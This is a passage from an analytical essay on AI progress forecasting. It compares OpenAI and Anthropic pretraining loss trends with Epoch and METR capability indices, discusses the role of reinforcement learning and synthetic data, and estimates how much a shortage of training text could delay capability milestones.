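Averaging over the stall and the recovery gives a more cautious trend. Loss fell by about 0.04 a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model that reached 0.76, by about autumn 2026 on gw's timeline. That is twice METR's earlier rate and about a quarter of its later one. At 0.04 a year, OpenAI would take one and a half to two years to go from 0.76 to 0.68–0.70.

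The catch-up account is about OpenAI, so it doesn't explain why loss seems to have fallen faster at Anthropic too. New hardware and AI that does part of the research could each have helped both companies. Anthropic's less distinct break may be a better guide to how much the whole industry has sped up. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki expects further acceleration and thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could arrive as early as 2027.

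Both accounts are hard to reconcile with a severe shortage of training data, so which one is right matters less for the data question. If OpenAI was catching up, engineering trouble had caused the plateau, and loss fell again when the trouble ended. If AI was speeding up research, the research still lowered the loss with whatever data OpenAI could get. It remains possible that a mild shortage slowed the fall without anyone noticing.

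### Why capability indices show no matching break

Techkoll reports that METR found no break in its own METR Capability Index or in the Epoch Capabilities Index in 2026, though one might be expected if base models improved so much faster that year. Such an index combines many benchmarks into one score, so that researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical method for this, which estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability on the same scale.

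Readers can check this contrast against scores published by Epoch AI. GPT-5.2 scored 153.3 in December 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in July 2026. That is a rise of about 13 points a year, close to the trend of 14 points a year since late 2024. The scores don't cover the GPT-6 models, which had the lowest losses, and each score is uncertain by a few points.

Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a December 5 research note. They think models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as a long chain of reasoning before an answer. A model that improves at this can score higher on benchmarks even if its base model predicts text no better than before. The balance between this ability and text prediction has varied among OpenAI's models, and both indices let models write at length. If most of OpenAI's gains in 2024 and 2025 came from better use of output tokens,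 and a larger share of its 2026 gains came from better pretraining, the index could rise steadily while the loss stayed flat and later fell.

METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its reports. It is plausible, partly because OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity. A simpler possibility is that the two measures change slope at different times because of how they are scaled, even if both track real progress. The size of an index point depends on how the statistical model spaces the benchmarks, and a 0.01 fall in loss may not reflect the same gain in ability at 0.9 as at 0.75.

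### Gains without lower loss

OpenAI's models from 2024 and 2025 provide fairly direct evidence that capability can rise without better pretraining. Lorica compares GPT-4o with o3, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length. Their pretraining losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's current scores for the two models are slightly closer together. Mowshowitz's observations about loss allow two more such comparisons.

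| Models with similar pretraining loss | Epoch Capabilities Index | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) and o3 (April 2025) | 128.8 and 147.1 | 18 points |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 126.2 and 153.3 | 27 points |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 137.6 and 158.7 | 21 points |

Epoch AI finds that the best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. At that pace, the step from GPT-4o to o3 would have taken three years, but OpenAI made it in 11 months. Anthropic had a similar experience. According to Techkoll, Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capability on measures such as Epoch AI's index but hardly changed the loss.

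Pretraining still contributes to performance. GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than GPT-4o and no reasoning training, scored about nine points higher. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to treating it as a complete measure.

In its first estimate of the wider acceleration, Epoch AI found that the growth rate of the best index score rose by 90% in April 2024, and that of METR's time horizon by 40% in October 2024. It noted that both changes roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. The April date is before OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September, so a single break point probably doesn't describe the change very well.

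A later study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), tried eight kinds of curve and tested how well each predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures: the index, the time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks. A separate straight line for reasoning models described the data best. It started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. Epoch AI adds that several things changed within a few months. Developers used more reinforcement learning and also let models use more compute on each answer, so the gain can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

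The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of task. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it may have too little data to show an acceleration. Still, the difference between WeirdML and the other measures is what one would expect if reinforcement learning mainly improves the skills that developers have training tasks for.

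Anthropic's acceleration may have the same cause as OpenAI's. In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist split Epoch AI's index by company and found that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist questions whether AI coding agents caused Anthropic's change, since OpenAI had a similar one a year earlier without such good agents. Large-scale reinforcement learning could explain both changes if it reached Anthropic later. That would weaken METR's estimate that AI assistance caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, an estimate the AI Futures Project used in its November forecasts. It would also mean that both companies' largest gains in these years came from a kind of training that uses very little web text.

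### Undisclosed data and a test set of code

An outsider can't work out from a loss curve how a developer achieved the loss. With the replication's constants from the worked calculation, a developer who has run out of text and uses 100 times the compute reaches the same loss as one who uses 25 times the compute and five times the text. The two look the same on a chart of loss against time, although the first needs four times as much compute. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, which would distinguish the two cases if the algorithms were the same. But algorithms change too, so an outsider would also need to know how many tokens each model was trained on and how many of them were new.

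The share of synthetic data matters for predicting whether loss will keep falling. Suppose half of the training text for OpenAI's latest models came from other models. The loss curve to date would look the same whether that text works as well as human text or helps only up to a certain share of the mixture. If it works as well, developers can make more of it whenever they have the compute, and the stock of public text stops being a useful limit. If it helps only up to a certain share, as some of the small experiments suggest, the recent fall in loss could include a gain that developers can't repeat.

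Patel and Han, who ran the 2026 experiment comparing newer model recipes with newer text, leave this question open. But they relay a point from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in data came from work automated researchers could do, such as training on different mixtures and keeping whichever worked best. AI might therefore speed up progress in data as well as in algorithms, which would support the proportional treatment in the AI Futures Model.

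OpenAI's choice of test text is another limitation. A developer can lower its model's loss on code by putting more code into the training mixture, and Raschka mentions this kind of adjustment as a likely source of future gains. The model may then have learned little more about medicine or law. In the rewriting experiment by Roberts and colleagues, for example, predictions improved far more for code than for Wikipedia articles. Loss could also fall without a gain in general ability if AI models wrote part of OpenAI's code, because later models trained on similar AI-written code might predict it unusually well.

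Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built the Paloma benchmark because they didn't want to assume that perplexity on one kind of text carries over to others. It measures how well a model predicts text from 546 domains, including individual Reddit communities and programming languages. OpenAI's single series measures loss only on the company's own source code. Developers have a great deal of code and can generate and test more, so this series would be one of the last places where a data shortage in fields with few written records would appear.

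### A penalty on pretraining text alone

These records are most relevant to forecasts that apply a penalty for public text running out. The penalty shouldn't start before 2026, because loss was still falling then. It could start later, since Villalobos and colleagues give 2028 as their median estimate for when the text will be used up.

The size of the penalty should also depend on how much progress comes from pretraining. Suppose a milestone would take T more years at the normal pace, counted from when text runs short. If a share w of capability growth depends on pretraining, and the shortage slows that part to a fraction f of its normal pace, then:

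delay = T × [1/(1 − w(1 − f)) − 1]

In the worked calculation, a hundredfold rise in compute with no new text gave an f of about 0.35 with the original Chinchilla constants and 0.70 with the replication's. For w, Epoch AI's trends suggest a rough value of 6/14, or 0.43, if the growth of non-reasoning models stands for pretraining and the growth of reasoning models for everything together. With T at two years, and f held constant for simplicity, the delays are:

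| Share of progress that depends on pretraining | Original constants | Replication's constants |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 3.7 years | 10 months |
| 43% | 9 months | 4 months |

A forecaster who applies a pretraining penalty to all progress may therefore overstate the delay by a factor of about three to five. Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the index score of OpenAI's models rose by more than 15 points a year while their loss barely changed. This might seem to suggest that w is close to zero, which would justify an even smaller penalty.

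Flat loss does not rule out a large contribution from pretraining. When pretraining becomes more efficient, a developer can train a model that has the same loss but is cheaper to run, and that model can make many more attempts at each reinforcement learning task. Patel and Han give the cost of running models during reinforcement learning as one reason developers train small models on so much data. Reinforcement learning was a small part of training at first, so developers could increase it much faster than their total compute. Once it takes up a large part of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does, so some of the gain since 2024 may have been a one-time jump.

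A penalty for limited pretraining text also leaves out the data limit on reinforcement learning, which is the supply of tasks that developers can score reliably. Developers have plenty of such tasks for an Automated Coder, so a forecaster has little reason to add more than a few months for data. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML suggests more caution about milestones that require skills developers haven't trained for. A forecaster would need a separate allowance for missing tasks for those milestones, and neither company's loss curve can help set it.
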